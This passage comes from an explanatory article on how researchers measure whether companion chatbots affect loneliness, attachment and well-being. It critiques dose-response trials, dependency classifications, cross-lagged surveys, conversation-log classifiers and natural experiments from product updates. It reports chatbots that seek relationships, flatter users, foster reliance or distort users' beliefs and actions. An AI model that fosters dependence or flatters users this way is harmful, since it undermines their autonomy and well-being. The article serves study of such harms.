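| Separation distress (sadness that conversations had ended) | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
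| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |

The subject of the conversations affected reliance about three times as much as the AI's manner did. A company that made its chatbot sound colder might therefore do little to reduce reliance if people kept discussing their troubles with it. Memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

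Using relationship-seeking AI for a month also made AI in general seem 11 points more conscious to users, although most participants still doubted that AI really is conscious.

### The peak in the middle

Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a dose of 0.5. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the strongest dose put people off, as a robot can when it looks almost human. They also tested 100 leading models and found that relationship-seeking had been increasing year by year. By 2025, recent models clustered around the equivalent of 0.3, fairly close to the peak.

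A straight line can't describe a peak, so the researchers fitted curves of the form

$$f(\lambda) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\lambda + \beta_2\lambda^2 + \beta_3\lambda^3$$

For separation distress, $\beta_1$ was positive and the other two coefficients were negative, so the curve climbs through the middle doses and then bends down. An invented curve with $\beta_1 = 8$, $\beta_2 = -4$ and $\beta_3 = -5$ has this shape:

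| Dose | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation distress compared with dose 0 | −7.0 | −4.4 | 0 | +2.4 | −1.0 |

A trial that compared only doses 0 and 1 would show friendliness slightly reducing attachment, while one that compared −1 with 0.5 would show a 9.4-point increase. Both results would be correct for the doses tested.

### Liking less and wanting more

Kirk and colleagues tested whether wanting diverges from liking, as it does in dependence. They measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the AI was, and wanting by asking them each Friday about separation distress.

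People found relationship-seeking AI more appealing at first, but over the month its appeal faded and they warmed to the relationship-avoiding versions. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week on average, and by a further 0.6 points a week for each unit of $\lambda$. The lift in mood after a conversation was 2.9 points larger with relationship-seeking AI, and it also shrank over the month. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a similar contrast from another multi-week study, in which flattering AI consistently made people feel good in the moment but did not increase their connection to the people in their lives.

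Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades and attachment grows in a good marriage. They are concerned because a good marriage usually brings growing understanding as well, whereas participants' sense of being understood by the AI fell by 1.7 points a week, and fell faster at higher doses.

A simpler explanation for the rise in separation distress may be that the study was ending. Participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". In the first three weeks that meant a weekend's break, but in the fourth it meant losing daily access for good. Most of the rise came in that final week. People may have been just as attached in week two without having any reason to feel sad. This wouldn't explain why the rise was steeper at higher doses, since everyone lost access on the same schedule. But it makes the average rise of 1.9 points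 a week a poor guide to how distress would change in a second month.

### Who stopped to say goodbye

Separation distress is self-reported, and it is only one of four signs of attachment in an account from Harvard. The others are staying close to someone, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. Kirk and colleagues therefore added a behavioural test in which participants who had finished everything else could leave or spend a little longer saying goodbye to the AI.

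After a month, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI. Their separation distress averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who did not, so the choice seems to reflect attachment. It probably also reflects politeness, because 28% of people in the single-exposure study said goodbye to an AI they had used only once.

The rate was highest at the moderate dose but also high at −1, so the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ significantly overall. The researchers suspect that people at −1 were curious about how such a cold system would respond, which suggests that people can have different reasons for the same behaviour. At −1, 15.8% felt worse after the goodbye, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

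### Effects on well-being

After a month, relationship-seeking AI had changed emotional health by −0.02 SD (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by 0.05 SD (−0.04 to 0.13), with higher scores meaning better health. These intervals are much narrower than those of the trial comparing Replika with word games. They make it unlikely that a relationship-seeking manner lowers emotional health by 0.15 SD in a month, but a drop of 0.05 SD is still quite possible.

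Everyone in the month-long study used a chatbot, so the comparison would not detect a harm common to all five doses. Averaging the two positive doses could also hide a harm that occurs only at the peak. If emotional health fell by 0.10 SD at a dose of 0.5 and not at all at the other doses, the comparison would show a fall of only 0.05 SD.

The topic of conversation did affect emotional health, which was 0.09 SD worse after a month of emotional conversations than after a month of political ones (−0.17 to −0.02). Both groups were asked to spend the same time with the same AI, so time taken from friends is unlikely to explain the gap. The emotional conversations may have led people to dwell on their problems, or arguing about policy may have done people some good. The result surprised the researchers and its adjusted p-value was 0.037, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

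### Why the single-exposure group is not a control group

Kirk and colleagues compared a month of emotional conversations and a month of political ones with the single-exposure study to find out whether the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good. People who talked politics for a month had emotional health 0.16 SD better than people who had done so once (0.08 to 0.25). For emotional conversations, the difference was −0.01 SD. The researchers conclude that a month of emotional conversations may be more a missed opportunity than a direct harm.

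The interval printed for that last estimate, −0.07 to 0.10, can't be quite right, because its midpoint is positive and the estimate is negative. Either the interval or the estimate probably has the wrong sign, but the difference is negligible either way.

A bigger problem is that participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Both samples came from the same online pool, but people who sign up for 20 conversations may have steadier routines, more free time or more enthusiasm for AI than people who sign up for one. The researchers adjusted for well-being at the start, but they couldn't adjust for how the two groups would have changed over the following month anyway. The month-long group also had a regular task and weekly reading, either health information or news coverage, and any of these could have affected their mood.

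The estimates of 0.16 and −0.01 should be read cautiously because they imply that political conversations came out 0.17 SD better than emotional ones, while the randomised comparison shows a gap of only 0.09 SD. If the statistical adjustments were otherwise alike, the remaining 0.08 SD must come from the single-exposure study, where people who had one political conversation ended up slightly worse than people who had one emotional conversation. That difference is probably chance, since a single chat is unlikely to have caused it a month later and topic had no significant effect in that study. If both single-exposure groups were pooled as one baseline, the month of political conversations would come out about 0.12 SD better and the month of emotional ones about 0.03 SD better.

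The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session, but some of that difference may exist because different kinds of people volunteer for a month than for a single session.

### How noise can look like dependency

Kirk and colleagues then sorted individuals into classes. They estimated a liking slope and a wanting slope for each person and considered only whether each was positive or negative.

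| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

They say the 23.4% whose wanting rose while their liking fell show signals of "dependency formation". The cutoff is a slope of zero, so this group includes both someone whose sadness rose from 12 to 13 while their liking fell from 71 to 70 and someone who can't bear to log off.

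If nobody had changed at all, random error would make each slope equally likely to rise or fall, and a quarter of people would land in each class. The wanting slopes are especially noisy because each is fitted to four weekly answers. If a single answer has a random error of $\sigma$ points, the slope has an error of $\sigma/\sqrt{5}$ points a week. With an assumed $\sigma$ of 15 points, that is 6.7 points a week, more than three times the average rise. A person whose sadness was truly rising at the average rate would then appear to be getting less sad 39% of the time.

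The researchers' statistical model reduces this problem by pulling each person's slope towards the average, which makes the slopes more accurate. But average separation distress was rising, so someone whose answers contained almost no information would tend to be classed as wanting the AI more.

Liking fell for 42.5% of people, and wanting rose for 68.2%. If these changes were independent, 29% of people (42.5% × 68.2%) would have shown both and been placed in the dependency class. The actual share was lower, at 23%, because liking and wanting mostly moved together. The 23% can't be read as the share of people who became dependent, though some may have. A better estimate would require simulating participants who don't change, adding realistic random error to their scores, and counting how many the method puts in the class.

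### One extra person in every 20

The number needed to harm (NNH) is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be harmed:

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{\text{risk if exposed} - \text{risk if not exposed}}$$

If a drug gives 6% of patients a rash and a placebo gives 1%, the number needed to harm (NNH) is 1/0.05, or 20. Kirk and colleagues report an NNH of 20 for relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding AI, 28 for emotional compared with political conversations, and 12 for both treatments compared with neither.

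An NNH of 20 means a difference of five percentage points. Together with the reported odds ratio of 1.32, it implies that about 26% of people were in the dependency class after using relationship-seeking AI, compared with 21% after using relationship-avoiding AI. For the combined comparison, the shares are about 26% and 18%. So nearly one person in five was classed as dependent on an unfriendly chatbot that argued with them about government policy, which suggests that much of the class is noise.

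The five-point difference comes from a randomised comparison, so noise should affect both groups about equally and doesn't explain the difference away. With about 730 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 9.3 points, and the number needed to harm (NNH) could be anything from 11 to about 150. A slight change in everyone's slopes could produce an NNH of 20 by moving a few people past the threshold, so that figure doesn't necessarily mean that one person in 20 became dependent and the other 19 were unaffected.

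A continuous analysis would report the slopes themselves. Separation distress rose about 0.9 points a week faster with relationship-seeking AI than with relationship-avoiding AI (0.6 points per unit of $\lambda$, with the two averages 1.5 units apart). Kirk and colleagues also subtracted each person's liking slope from their wanting slope, and found that the companionship conditions raised this score by 0.44 to 0.65 SD. With 730 people on each side, a difference of 0.44 SD is about eight standard errors from zero, while the five-point difference between the classes is only a little over two. Sorting people into classes discarded most of the evidence. (The 0.44 is measured against the spread of people's slopes, so it isn't comparable with an effect of 0.44 SD on loneliness.)

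Researchers disagree about whether to call these patterns "dependency". *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk from the AI Security Institute, describes them as addiction-like. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) covers a review of 12 studies that found meaningful bonds and a wide spectrum of involvement, but no demonstration of true attachment or behavioural addiction. Kirk and colleagues note that larger doses usually strengthen an addiction, whereas their largest dose put people off. That comparison is loose because $\lambda$ changes what the chatbot is like, not how much of it people get. A fairer comparison with drinking would vary the number of hours people spend with the chatbot.

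### Choosing doses, duration and curve shapes

Nobody has yet randomly assigned people to different amounts of companion chatbot use at scale. Heavier users did worse in the trial by Fang and colleagues, but they chose how much to use the chatbot. A new study could randomly assign current users to no companion use, 10 minutes, 30 minutes or an hour a day. Comparison with the no-use group would also reveal any harm common to every kind of chatbot.

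For friendliness, the useful doses to test are now between 0 and 1, where both the peak and most products seem to lie. Five doses half a unit apart can't locate a peak precisely. More doses would help, but for a fixed sample, each added dose makes the groups smaller. Kirk and colleagues had about 360 people per dose who finished the study, enough to detect a difference of about 0.21 SD between any two doses before adjusting for starting scores. Detecting a difference of 0.10 SD would take 1,570 people per dose, or 7,850 for five doses. If the chosen curve has the right shape, fitting it takes fewer people because the data from every dose help to estimate it.

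Researchers should choose the shape of the dose-response curve before they see the data. Kirk and colleagues planned to compare positive doses with negative ones, but prioritized curves after seeing that the results weren't linear. They also reported the planned comparison, which is good practice. But a cubic curve has four coefficients, so five doses provide very little information for testing its fit. A second study with new doses would be a much better check.

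Lengthening a study reduces the random error in each person's slope more than proportionally. With one rating a week for $n$ weeks, that error is $\sigma/\sqrt{n(n^2-1)/12}$. With the same assumed $\sigma$ of 15, it falls from 6.7 points a week in a four-week study to 2.3 in an eight-week study and 1.3 in a twelve-week study. The formula assumes steady change, but saying goodbye to the chatbot in the last week would disrupt that. Researchers could address this by randomising the end date. If half the participants lost access in week eight and the other half kept it until week twelve, the difference between the groups in week eight would show how much of the sadness comes from the ending itself.

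## Following users through surveys and conversation logs

Even a twelve-week experiment would be short compared with the time some people spend with a chatbot. About half the Character.AI users in a Stanford survey had been on the platform for more than a year. Researchers could hardly pay thousands of people to keep talking to a chatbot for that long, and few ethics committees would let them assign anyone to four hours of it a day. Observational studies can follow people for a year or more, include the heaviest users, and record how people use chatbots by choice.

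Users in these studies decide for themselves how much to chat, so when loneliness and chatbot use rise together, researchers can't tell which caused the other.

### Which came first

Timing offers a clue. In a cross-lagged analysis, researchers measure loneliness ($L$) and chatbot use ($C$) at least twice, then use both of the first measurements to predict each of the second ones:

$$L_2 = aL_1 + bC_1 + \text{error} \qquad\qquad C_2 = cC_1 + dL_1 + \text{error}$$

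If $b$ is positive, then among people who were equally lonely in the first survey, the heavier chatbot users were lonelier in the second. If $d$ is positive, which can be true at the same time, then among people who used chatbots equally, the lonelier ones went on to use them more.

This simple version can find effects that don't exist. Suppose that some people are always fairly lonely, that some people always chat a lot, that these are often the same people, and that neither habit affects the other. Let permanent differences make up 70% of the variation in each survey's scores and passing ups and downs the rest, and let the permanent parts correlate at 0.4. One person's loneliness scores in the two surveys then correlate at 0.7. Loneliness and chatbot use correlate at 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, whichever surveys the scores come from. With all scores in SD units, the analysis gives

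$$b = \frac{0.28 - 0.7 \times 0.28}{1 - 0.28^2} \approx 0.09$$

A study of 1,000 people would almost certainly find this coefficient statistically significant, even though chatbots had no effect on anyone in the example. This is because a single loneliness score measures a person's usual loneliness imperfectly, and their chatbot use gives some further information about it.

With three or more surveys, researchers can separate each person's usual level from their temporary departures from it, and apply the two equations only to the departures. The software estimates the usual level as a hidden variable, because subtracting the average of a few surveys would distort the result. Researchers can then test whether Ruth, the invented user, becomes lonelier than usual after a period of chatting more than usual. This controls for anything constant about her, such as her temperament or upbringing,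 but not for anything that changes during the study, such as a break-up.

### Four surveys in a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. The details here come from Hedrih (2026), *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. Of the 2,149 people who completed at least one survey, 979 completed all four and another 466 completed three. Their average age was 40. In each survey, participants reported how emotionally isolated they had felt over the past four months and how often they had used chatbots socially in that time, such as for conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use each time, and average use did not change significantly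 over the year.

Folk and Dunn found that when people's social chatbot use increased, they tended to report more emotional isolation four months later. The study measured isolation with a single question. Chatbot use did not significantly predict a decline in social connection, for which the study had a broader and more stable measure. According to Hedrih, people who felt more isolated or less connected later used chatbots more.

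The two measures may give different results because they cover different things. A person can feel more cut off without losing any friends, and researchers have little change to explain when a measure hardly moves in four months. A significant result on only one measure also doesn't show that the two effects differ, as with loneliness and mood in the abstention trial.

Random error could produce the same disagreement even if chatbots had no effect. Testing whether chatbot use predicts later loneliness requires controlling for earlier loneliness, and a noisy question controls for it poorly. Suppose that loneliness leads people to use chatbots (a correlation of 0.3), that true loneliness correlates at 0.8 from one survey to the next, and that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. A single question with a reliability of 0.6 would give a false cross-lagged coefficient of 0.08, while a longer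 scale with a reliability of 0.9 would give 0.02. With about 1,000 people, the coefficient of 0.08 would probably be statistically significant, and the coefficient of 0.02 probably would not.

These numbers are invented, and Folk and Dunn's single question may be better than the example assumes. But the example shows why the broader measure deserves at least as much weight, even though its result is less striking. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory rather than specified in advance. They also asked about several life events, including moves, break-ups and new relationships. A break-up tended to precede a loss of social connection but not a rise in chatbot use, so break-ups are unlikely to explain the link.

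The finding that loneliness leads to chatbot use is better supported, so comparing users with non-users at a single point in time will tend to make chatbots look more harmful than they are. The evidence that chatbots also cause loneliness comes more from the French trial, which assigned the conversations at random, than from this survey.

### Character.AI users

Stanford researchers Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied people who had already chosen a companion product. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026, they surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. They also used 464,687 messages that 237 of these adults donated.

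Only 11.8% of the participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots. But 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" to describe their relationship with a chatbot, and 92.9% of those who donated chats had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship. Evidently, many people who come to chatbots for entertainment end up using them partly for company.

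Users who came mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on well-being than others who used chatbots equally intensively (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70). The score is the average of six questions, including ones on life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging, apparently on a seven-point scale. Judging by the spread of answers, 0.48 points is a little over a third of a standard deviation. The other two measures of companionship, based on descriptions and donated chats, were also associated with lower well-being.

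This gap depends heavily on what the researchers hold constant. In a model that included the number of close friends and relatives, but not the intensity of use, the gap shrank to 0.22 points and was only just significant. People with fewer close ties were more likely to want companionship from a chatbot and had much lower well-being, so part of the gap probably existed before they started using one. Zhang and colleagues found no sign that chatbots made up for a small social circle.

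They also found a wider gap among people who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more. Both results may be real, but they held only in a small group, the about 130 people who named companionship as their main use, and not among those whose descriptions merely mentioned it.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a model that explained about half the variation in loneliness. Neuroticism, social network size and problematic use predicted loneliness in the model, but chatbot usage did not directly predict it. If chatbots make people lonelier by leading to problematic use or by shrinking their social networks, a model that holds those two variables constant removes that effect.

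### The same platform a year later

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, added a second survey. Of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 answered again after an average of 12 months, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers fitted two equations, where $X$ is the intensity of chatbot use and $W$ is well-being:

$$X_2 = aX_1 + \dots \qquad\qquad W_2 = rW_1 + bX_2 + cX_1 + \dots$$

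The product $ab$ is the part of the link between earlier use and later well-being that is mediated by continued use. It was −0.03 SD and statistically significant. The direct part of the link, $c$, was also −0.03 SD but not significant. Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained use is associated with lower well-being.

However, the significant part depends on $b$, which links use and well-being in the same survey, so it can't show which came first. The total, $c + ab$, is a better guide because it compares earlier use with later well-being. It is about −0.06 SD for each SD of use. If the other variables explained half the variation in later well-being, the 95% confidence interval for a sample of 439 would be roughly −0.13 to 0.01. The study is therefore consistent with a small harm, although the interval barely includes zero.

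To test displacement, the second survey also asked how much time people spent with others in person. More intensive users spent less (−0.17 SD), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Time with others statistically accounted for much of the link between chatbot use and well-being. But the first survey hadn't included the question, so the researchers couldn't tell whether people's social lives had shrunk. Someone who had moved to a new city that year might see fewer people, feel worse and chat more because of the move.

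Nearly 63% of the original participants did not come back, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Happier people and more intensive users were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the equations for it. The correction works only if the model of who returns is right. Like the reweighting in the abstention trial, it can't account for events during the study.

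Losing so many people may help explain why the results reversed. In the first study, more intensive users reported higher well-being, by 0.27 points per SD of use, but in the follow-up they reported lower well-being. One possible reason is that some people tend to agree with survey questions whatever the subject. Since most of the well-being questions were worded positively, these people would score high on both use and well-being, and they may have been among those who left. Or chatbots may be pleasant at first and less so later. Researchers would need at least one more survey round to settle this and to separate a person's usual level from temporary changes.

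### Reading millions of ChatGPT conversations

Conversation logs show what users typed or said, while surveys depend on what they remember and are willing to report. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI with the MIT Media Lab. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, in which users talk to ChatGPT aloud.

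The researchers wrote 25 classifiers, each a question for a language model to answer about a conversation. Five were broad, covering loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 covered specific signs, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT calling someone "honey". To save computing time, the researchers ran a specific classifier only if a related broad one had flagged the conversation. A sign of attachment would therefore go uncounted in a conversation the broad classifiers missed.

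To study heavy use, Phang and colleagues assembled a group of "power users". Each day they added the top 1,000 senders of voice messages, who then stayed in the group for the rest of the study. The power users' conversations set off every classifier more often than those of a random sample of voice users, in some cases more than twice as often.

The distribution behind the averages is very uneven. Among roughly 6,000 power users who spoke mainly English, most rarely or never set off a given classifier, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The rate rose steeply in the top tenth, passing 50% for a few people. An average for all ChatGPT users would barely reflect this group, but studying the top tenth is little help in understanding people like Ruth.

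The researchers also fitted a trend line for each power user with at least 14 days of use. Most lines were flat or sloped down, while a small number of users showed increasing emotional signs. This is mildly reassuring, but the selection method would produce some decline anyway, because people entered the group on a day of unusually heavy ChatGPT use, perhaps during a bad week that would usually pass. To avoid this problem, researchers could choose users by one month's activity and start the trend line in the next.

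Phang and colleagues linked the logs to a short survey with 4,076 responses. About 400 respondents had enough conversations in English to analyse. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, so the classifiers detect something users recognise. The survey did not measure whether those people were lonelier than before, and the researchers could not tell whether rising emotional use came from ChatGPT or from events in a user's life.

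One version of the method counts a conversation as emotional if any single message is, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the length of the conversation, just as the chance of a rule-breaking reply does. Heavy users have more long conversations, so they would look more emotional even if they weren't. The researchers avoided this in the main analysis of the logs by classifying each conversation as a whole.

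### Counting the mild cases

OpenAI's classifiers answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead had Claude Opus 4.5 rate about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 on seven scales, each graded none, mild, moderate or severe.

Three of the scales measure what the researchers call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort a person's beliefs, replace their own value judgments, or lead them to act against their values. The other four cover conditions that may increase this risk, including attachment and reliance. The table converts the approximate rates in Anthropic's summary of the study into conversations per 10,000.

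| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe | All three grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 250 | 182 | 30 | 462 |
| Action distortion | 213 | 88 | 2 | 303 |
| Reality distortion | 167 | 41 | 8 | 215 |
| Value judgment distortion | 143 | 48 | 5 | 195 |
| Attachment | 67 | 21 | 8 | 96 |
| Reliance and dependency | 67 | 21 | 4 | 92 |
| Authority projection | 57 | 1 | 3 | 61 |

Action distortion is the rarest of the seven when only severe cases are counted. Including all grades makes it about 180 times as frequent and the second most common. The same change raises attachment from 8 to 96 conversations in 10,000.

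The larger totals include mild cases, so they aren't counts of harm. Mild attachment means a comfortable bond and pleasant routines in someone whose sense of worth doesn't depend on the AI, and many people would call that a benefit. Mild action distortion includes asking "should I send this now?" Moderate attachment is more worrying because the AI takes the place of other relationships.

Grades are most useful for detecting shifts from one grade to another. If a fifth of the mildly attached conversations became moderate next year, the moderate count would rise from 21 to 34, but a company that published only the severe count would still report 8.

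The mild grades are also the easiest to get wrong. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one grade of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-grade scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would fail only on the severe cases. Because nearly all conversations belong in "none", even a low rate of mistaking "none" for "mild" matters a great deal. If the model wrongly rated 0.3% of ordinary conversations as mildly attached, it would add about 30 false cases in every 10,000, nearly half of the 67 it found.

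A reader of *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a post about the study, makes a similar objection to the severe grade. The reader suspects they would misread more than one in 1,000 harmless conversations as deeply manipulative, which is higher than the rate of severe cases. The study also missed some real cases, because a first, cheaper filter discarded roughly a tenth of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe.

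### Where to set the alarm

Any automated count depends on the classifier's threshold for flagging a conversation. Suppose that 1% of conversations show real dependence and that the classifier scores them 2 SD higher on average than the rest. A threshold 2 SD above the average for the rest flags 2.8% of all conversations. Raising it to 3 SD lowers the published rate to 0.3%, a more than ninefold drop without any change in the users.

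OpenAI's published rates of crisis and attachment also depend on such a choice, so logs are better for comparing rates than for estimating absolute ones. If researchers apply the same classifier with the same setting in January and June, most of its errors will appear in both months, and a change in the rate is more likely to be real. Publishing results for several settings would also help, because a real increase should usually show up in more than one.

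Comparisons can still mislead when the conversations change. Sharma and colleagues applied their ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, but the researchers could not tell whether Claude was affecting people more, users had become readier to discuss personal problems, or different people were giving ratings. For instance, as chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people click thumbs down over a wrong answer, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated ones.

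Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a poor measure of harm. Users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Approval fell below average when users had apparently acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but not when they had apparently come to believe something false.

### What the logs leave out

Like OpenAI's attachment figures, logs miss whatever users don't mention. They also cover only one company's product, so if Ruth switches to another chatbot, she will appear to have cut down. Sharma and colleagues found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a belief had actually been distorted. They consider this a lower bound because people rarely come back to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

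Privacy makes the gap harder to close. In Phang and colleagues' main analysis, no human read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the classifiers' answers, linked to an internal user number. Sharma and colleagues say that privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, so they could not follow a person across chats. They could hardly detect a slow increase in reliance, because each conversation might correctly receive the same mild grade while the number of conversations doubled.

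Users can donate their chats for closer study, but those who do are unusual. About one in five of the Character.AI users in the first Stanford study donated chats, for a $20 bonus. They had to install a browser extension, and they chose which conversations to share. People are probably least willing to share the conversations most relevant to studying harm.

The best compromise may be to ask a random sample of users to answer a short questionnaire every few months about loneliness, sleep and time with friends, and to let the company link their answers to their logs. The company would only need to keep summary measures of the conversations. This would combine Folk and Dunn's repeated surveys with a record of use that doesn't depend on memory. People who refused would still be missing from the data, but the company could check whether they used the chatbot differently from those who agreed.

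### When the company changes the product

When a company changes its chatbot for everyone at once, researchers can treat the change as a natural experiment. Users did not choose the change, so their loneliness can't have caused it.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of two such changes by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. In February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which many users found colder than its predecessor. The researchers classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each change. Negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Among posts that expressed an attachment-related loss, about 20% on the Replika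 forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

These are percentages of posts, and the people who post can change overnight. Suppose a forum normally has 1,000 posts, of which 130 are negative. If the update brought in 400 complaints from people who had never posted before, the negative share would rise to 38% even though none of the regulars felt any different. Following the same people before and after the update would avoid this problem. De Freitas also points out that Reddit users are probably heavier users than most, and that words in a post aren't a clinical assessment.

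Complaints about a worse product could also look like grief. To separate the two, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost their AI companion or various other things. Users expected about as much disappointment over the companion as over a favourite app or brand, but more mourning than for any other technology. They expected only the loss of a pet to be worse. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events* covers a separate study of posts by people campaigning to keep GPT-4o, the older ChatGPT model. About 27% of the posts showed attachment to the model as a companion, while 13% concerned reliance on it for work.

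Other disruptions have had similar effects. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a preprint by Do and colleagues, who compiled a list of 30 disruptions to AI companions and found that anxiety, stress, grief and suicide-related language on Reddit increased immediately afterward.

Grief after an update is good evidence that users were attached to their companion, but not that having it harmed them. The update itself causes the distress, and De Freitas regards users' vulnerability to a company's decisions as the main risk. To learn whether the companion had made people lonelier, researchers would have to keep measuring loneliness for months after the grief had faded, and compare users who lost their companion with similar users who didn't.

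Starting to use a companion chatbot is a weaker natural experiment because people choose when to start. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found more signs of loneliness and depression in the Reddit posts of Replika users than in those of comparison groups. Researchers can match people on what they wrote beforehand, but someone who downloads Replika the week after a divorce may never have mentioned the divorce online.

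Outages avoid that problem, since users rarely expect them. When a service fails for an evening, researchers could see whether people ring a friend, go to bed earlier or wait. But one evening is too short to change how lonely someone is, so outages are much better for studying attachment and displacement than for measuring lasting harm.

A company could run a randomised trial of a planned update in ordinary use by giving the new version to a randomly chosen half of its users a month before the rest and sending both halves the same loneliness questionnaire. With 1,570 responses from each half, it could detect a difference of 0.10 SD. Phang and colleagues argue that users should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being, so the company would have to ask for consent first, and the results would apply only to users who gave it.

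## Adding small changes up across a population

Suppose a company ran a larger version of that trial and found that its update made users 0.05 SD less satisfied with their lives. On a scale from 0 to 10 with an SD of 2 points, that is a tenth of a point, which no single user would notice. Across ten million users, it adds up to a million points. Epidemiologists have argued since the 1980s about how seriously to take such totals, mostly for heart disease.

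### Rose's prevention paradox

In "Sick individuals and sick populations" (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out that the reasons one person falls ill and another doesn't may differ from the reasons an illness is common in one country and rare in another. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, Rose wrote, researchers studying individuals would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only people's susceptibility would differ. Chatbots could pose the same problem. If nearly everyone in a country used one, comparing lonely people with the rest would show who was susceptible but would miss any rise in loneliness that chatbots had caused across the population.

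Rose also showed that a large group at low risk can produce more cases than a small group at high risk. The chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome rises steeply with the mother's age, but most mothers are young.

| Mother's age | Share of all births | Share of Down's syndrome births | Risk per 1,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 78% | 51% | 0.7 |
| 30–34 | 16% | 20% | 1.3 |
| 35–39 | 5% | 16% | 3.7 |
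| 40–44 | 0.95% | 11% | 13.1 |
| 45 and over | 0.05% | 2% | 34.6 |

Mothers aged 40 and over had by far the highest risk but accounted for only 13% of the cases, while mothers under 30 accounted for half.

A measure that greatly benefits a population may therefore offer little to each person who takes part, which Rose called the prevention paradox. Seat belts are one of Rose's examples, since most people who wear one would have been fine without it. Similarly, a product could do a lot of harm in total while harming each user very little.

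In *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990), Rose and Day used data from 52 populations in 32 countries to test whether the number of cases in a population rises and falls with its average. The correlation between a population's average and its share of people with extreme values was 0.85 for blood pressure, 0.94 for body mass index (BMI), 0.97 for alcohol intake and 0.78 for sodium intake. They concluded that such distributions move up and down as a whole.

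*Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention* cites Rose's estimate, based on an American survey, that as much as three-quarters of the social disability related to depression may occur in people who score too low to count as cases.

### Shifts that aren't shared equally

The correlations are weaker evidence for a shared shift than they look, because the average includes the extreme values. For example, most people in every country might drink 5 units of alcohol a week and the rest 50, with countries differing only in the share of heavy drinkers. Average consumption would then correlate perfectly with that share, even though moderate drinkers drank the same amount everywhere.

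Body weight is a real example of an uneven shift. *Early childhood linear growth faltering in low-income and middle-income countries* cites surveys from the United States and other countries in which the distribution of BMI widened as its average rose, so some people gained much more than others. For this reason, Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, doubt that shifting the whole population is necessarily the best way to prevent adult obesity. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* adds that when many cases come from a high-risk group, focusing on that group can be more efficient.

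An average fall of 0.05 SD in well-being could mean that every user got worse by 0.05 SD, or that 5% of users got worse by a full SD and the other 95% didn't change. The table compares these two cases. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that higher scores are worse, and that the 5% started out no better or worse off than everyone else.

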